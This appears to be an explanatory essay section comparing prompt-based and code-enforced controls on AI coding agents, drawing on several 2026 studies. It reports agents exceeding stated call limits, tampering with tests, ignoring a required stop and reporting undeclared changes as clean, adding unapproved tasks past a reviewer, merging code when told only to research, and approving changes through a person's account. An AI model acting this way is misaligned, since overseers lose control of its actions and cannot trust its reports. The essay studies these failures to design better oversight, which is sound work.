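A program can't reinterpret a failure as a pass, but it checks only what its author specified. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026), agents translated a particle physics program from Fortran to C++. The check on each translated file first alters the file and confirms that a benchmark result changes, which shows that the benchmark uses the file. It then runs the unaltered file and compares the result with the original program's.

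This check is stricter than most because it also verifies the test itself, but it still let incompatible solutions pass. One file defined four levels of numerical precision, and the specification didn't explain how to translate them. Some agents wrote real C++ types and others wrote plain integers. Both versions passed the full benchmark suite because the rest of the translated code never used these definitions. One agent noticed the gap and flagged the file for a person to review, which was the right response because no benchmark could show what the scientists wanted.

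### Three kinds of enforcement

A correct verdict is useless if the agent can ignore it. Hartman distinguishes three ways of getting agents to comply. The first is persuasion, which means telling the agent in the prompt what it must and must not do. Anthropic's rule that coding agents may change only the pass field of the feature list is an example. The second is to write a strong specification and plan, then largely trust the agent to follow them. Hartman's example is Spec Kit. The third is to use controls that the agent cannot edit, which Hartman built Consort to provide.

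In Consort, an ordinary program decides which step comes next, so an agent can't skip a gate or lose its place after compaction. A person approves the specification and the list of tests, and the program then freezes both. One agent writes the code and another handles the tests. The program records a pass only after the tests succeed on a fresh copy of the database. After a failure, the agent may repair the code but not the tests, and cases it can't resolve go to a person. If a later feature legitimately replaces earlier behaviour, a separate step revises only the affected tests and runs them again.

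Agents sometimes tamper with the tests or records that determine whether their work passes, which is a good reason to keep both out of their reach. But these controls enforce bad criteria as strictly as good ones. If the approved test for the password reset requires a particular message, the agent has to produce that message until a person changes the test.

Hartman compared Consort with four other frameworks and concluded that only Consort fully enforces its rules during the build. He chose the points of comparison himself, and one of the others, BMAD, added gates enforced in code while he was revising the paper. He concedes that Consort works with fewer coding agents than the other frameworks and is too heavy for a throwaway prototype. Its effect on code quality is still untested.

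### Limits in prompts and limits in code

Dhruv and colleagues provide some evidence on the difference between asking and enforcing. They ran the translation job fourteen times. In some runs, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, in a loop of at most five cycles. CodeScribe, the researchers' own harness, enforced its limits in code. A second version of the loop used Claude Code and stated the limits only in prompts. They also tried a larger Claude Code workflow with many agents working in parallel. The runs that used Claude Opus 5 throughout allow the closest comparison:

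| Harness | Where the limits were | Files translated per run | Cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScribe loop, three runs | In code | 15, 14, 12 | $1.05, $0.95, $1.07 |
| Claude Code loop, two runs | In prompts | 15, 13 | $1.18, $1.88 |
| Claude Code with parallel agents, one run | In prompts | 15 | $2.91 |

The limit was 30 model calls per pass. Agents whose prompts stated the limit often exceeded it, and one made 67 calls. No agent in CodeScribe exceeded it, because the program enforced the limit.

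Enforcement did not produce more translated files. It may have reduced the cost, but the harnesses also differed in their tools and in how they reused earlier text. The cheaper Claude Code run also benefited from notes from a previous run. Strict controls can also hinder the agent. Two CodeScribe runs with Claude Sonnet 5 finished only three files each, partly because the agent kept retrying commands that had failed or that the harness had rejected.

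The gate in these runs was a script. Agents worked on groups of about five files, and only a person could record a finished group as approved. The script would not open a new group while three finished ones were waiting for approval, or while a waiting group contained a failed file. This let an agent keep working while the reviewer was asleep, but kept it from building for days on work that nobody had checked.

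### Nine features under instructions alone

Abdo and Brom (November 2026) examined the opposite case, a workflow for Claude Code in which almost every control is an instruction. In its six stages, the agent records a product decision, writes a specification, writes a plan, lists the tasks, carries them out and archives the documents. The user has to approve each of the first four documents before the agent continues.

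A reviewer agent, which can read files but not change them, checks every document against a fixed list of defects for that stage. It labels each finding as blocking, serious or an observation. The main agent must fix the blocking ones and report the rest to the user. During execution, the main agent hands each task to a new agent with a list of the files it may change. After every block of tasks, the main agent compares the files in the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round, and must stop if it finds a changed file that no task had declared.

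The study covers nine features in seven projects, including a Fortran solver, several Python programs, revisions of two technical books and the paper itself. Agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks.

The main agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. A cloud-sync program caused six of them. In three cases, the main agent had made changes that the authors requested or authorized during the round. In another, a test command had rebuilt some files, and in the last, an agent had run a syntax check on its own initiative and left files behind. The rule required a stop every time, but the check stopped the work in only four cases, only one of which involved an agent's change. In three others, the main agent noted a reason and continued.

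When Abdo and Brom read all the entries, they found additional undeclared changes that the main agent had recorded as clean.

In one book project, the main agent bypassed both the authors and a reviewer. It asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. Their answer was unclear, but the agent took it as permission and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer correctly reported that nobody had approved them, but nothing obliged the main agent to wait. It edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes without asking the authors, who later objected and had the changes reversed.

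The reviewer was more useful on documents. Reports survive for 20 of them, and the reviewer found at least one blocking defect in 15 on first review, including every specification and every task list. Across all reviews, it cited subjective acceptance criteria 11 times and task checks that nobody could run as written 9 times. "Password reset is secure" would be a subjective criterion. Such faults are easy to fix before any code exists, so it makes sense to have an evaluator review the criteria before it uses them to judge the work. But the findings are unconfirmed, and the reviewer may have been too strict. It found nothing wrong in only 5 of 111 reports, although it was instructed to expect that result most of the time.

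These reviews used at least 11.7 million tokens. The workflow called for one review per document, but in the three projects where at least part of the main agent's transcripts survive, the agent ordered 51 additional reviews, which used three quarters of the reviewer's recorded tokens there. Thirty of the 51 came after a report with no blocking defects. Most of those thirty look needless, but six found a blocking defect in the revised document that a strict limit of one review would have missed. Abdo and Brom suggest showing the user the cost of each further review and letting them decide, though they haven't tested this.

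The study had no control condition, so it can't show what the reviews or file checks prevented. The authors designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed logs that Claude Code had written. The logs do show that the main agent mostly decided to continue when it had to enforce rules on itself.

### Approvals through a person's account

Requiring a person's approval seems to solve this, if a person actually gives it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup where he is the technical lead and three people direct many coding agents. From 3 October, GitHub blocked any change to the main version of the product unless the tests had passed and an account other than the author's had approved it. All 263 changes in the following two weeks met this condition, excluding routine updates by a bot.

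For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to an agent. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub recorded them all as his, so nobody can now show that a person decided any particular one. Agents using his account also had the power to change the approval rule itself.

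Instructions did not reliably restrain these agents either. One agent, told to do research and take no action, merged two changes into the product. Of 45 standing corrections the company had written for its agents, 35 existed only as text, and software fully enforced three.

A script also gave false verdicts when it recorded four changes as having passed their tests, although three had failed and the fourth was merged without a test run. The script had read a general status instead of the result of the required test. The company then changed it to look up that test's result for the exact version of the code.

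An approval also has to apply to the version that is merged. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because someone had changed the code afterwards. A gate should likewise cancel any verdict, whoever gave it, if the work changes afterwards. One engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", but GitHub has no category for conditional approvals, so it counted both as full approvals and they were merged without the condition being met.

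The two engineers told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values, and that just reading the changed code added little. One found a test that passed in the company's automatic checks but failed in three of five runs on their own machine. Answers from two people to their manager's questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that a person at a gate should spend less time reading and more time testing.

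Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and letting only people change the rules. Three days after the study ended, the company had not made these changes, so they remain untested there. The case covers one small company, and its author was also the person whose approvals were in doubt.

### Which judge for which criterion

None of these studies compared all four judges on the same gates. The following division is therefore a judgment based on the errors each judge made:

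| Criterion | Suitable judge | What makes the verdict binding |
|---|---|---|
| The application builds, earlier tests pass, a token expires after an hour | A test program that the builder can't edit | The harness runs it and starts the next milestone only after a pass |
| Only permitted files have changed | A program that compares the contents of files | The harness stops the work and asks a person about unexpected changes |
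| Both devices show the login page after a reset | A test program, or an evaluator with two browsers | The harness accepts a pass only with saved evidence for the current version |
| Nothing in the application contradicts the specification | A fresh evaluator with the specification and the running application | The harness returns failures to the builder and sends disputes to the requester |
| The pages look good and read clearly | An evaluator tuned on examples that the requester has graded | The requester looks at an early version and at the final one |
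| A rule needs changing, a question is open, or a step is irreversible | The requester | Approval comes through an account that no agent can use |

The working agent should run every check it can before it reaches the gate, so that it can fix many faults without waiting for anyone. These checks may be enough for a short, harmless job, but on a long run the agent's own "pass" should only count as a request for someone else to check the work.
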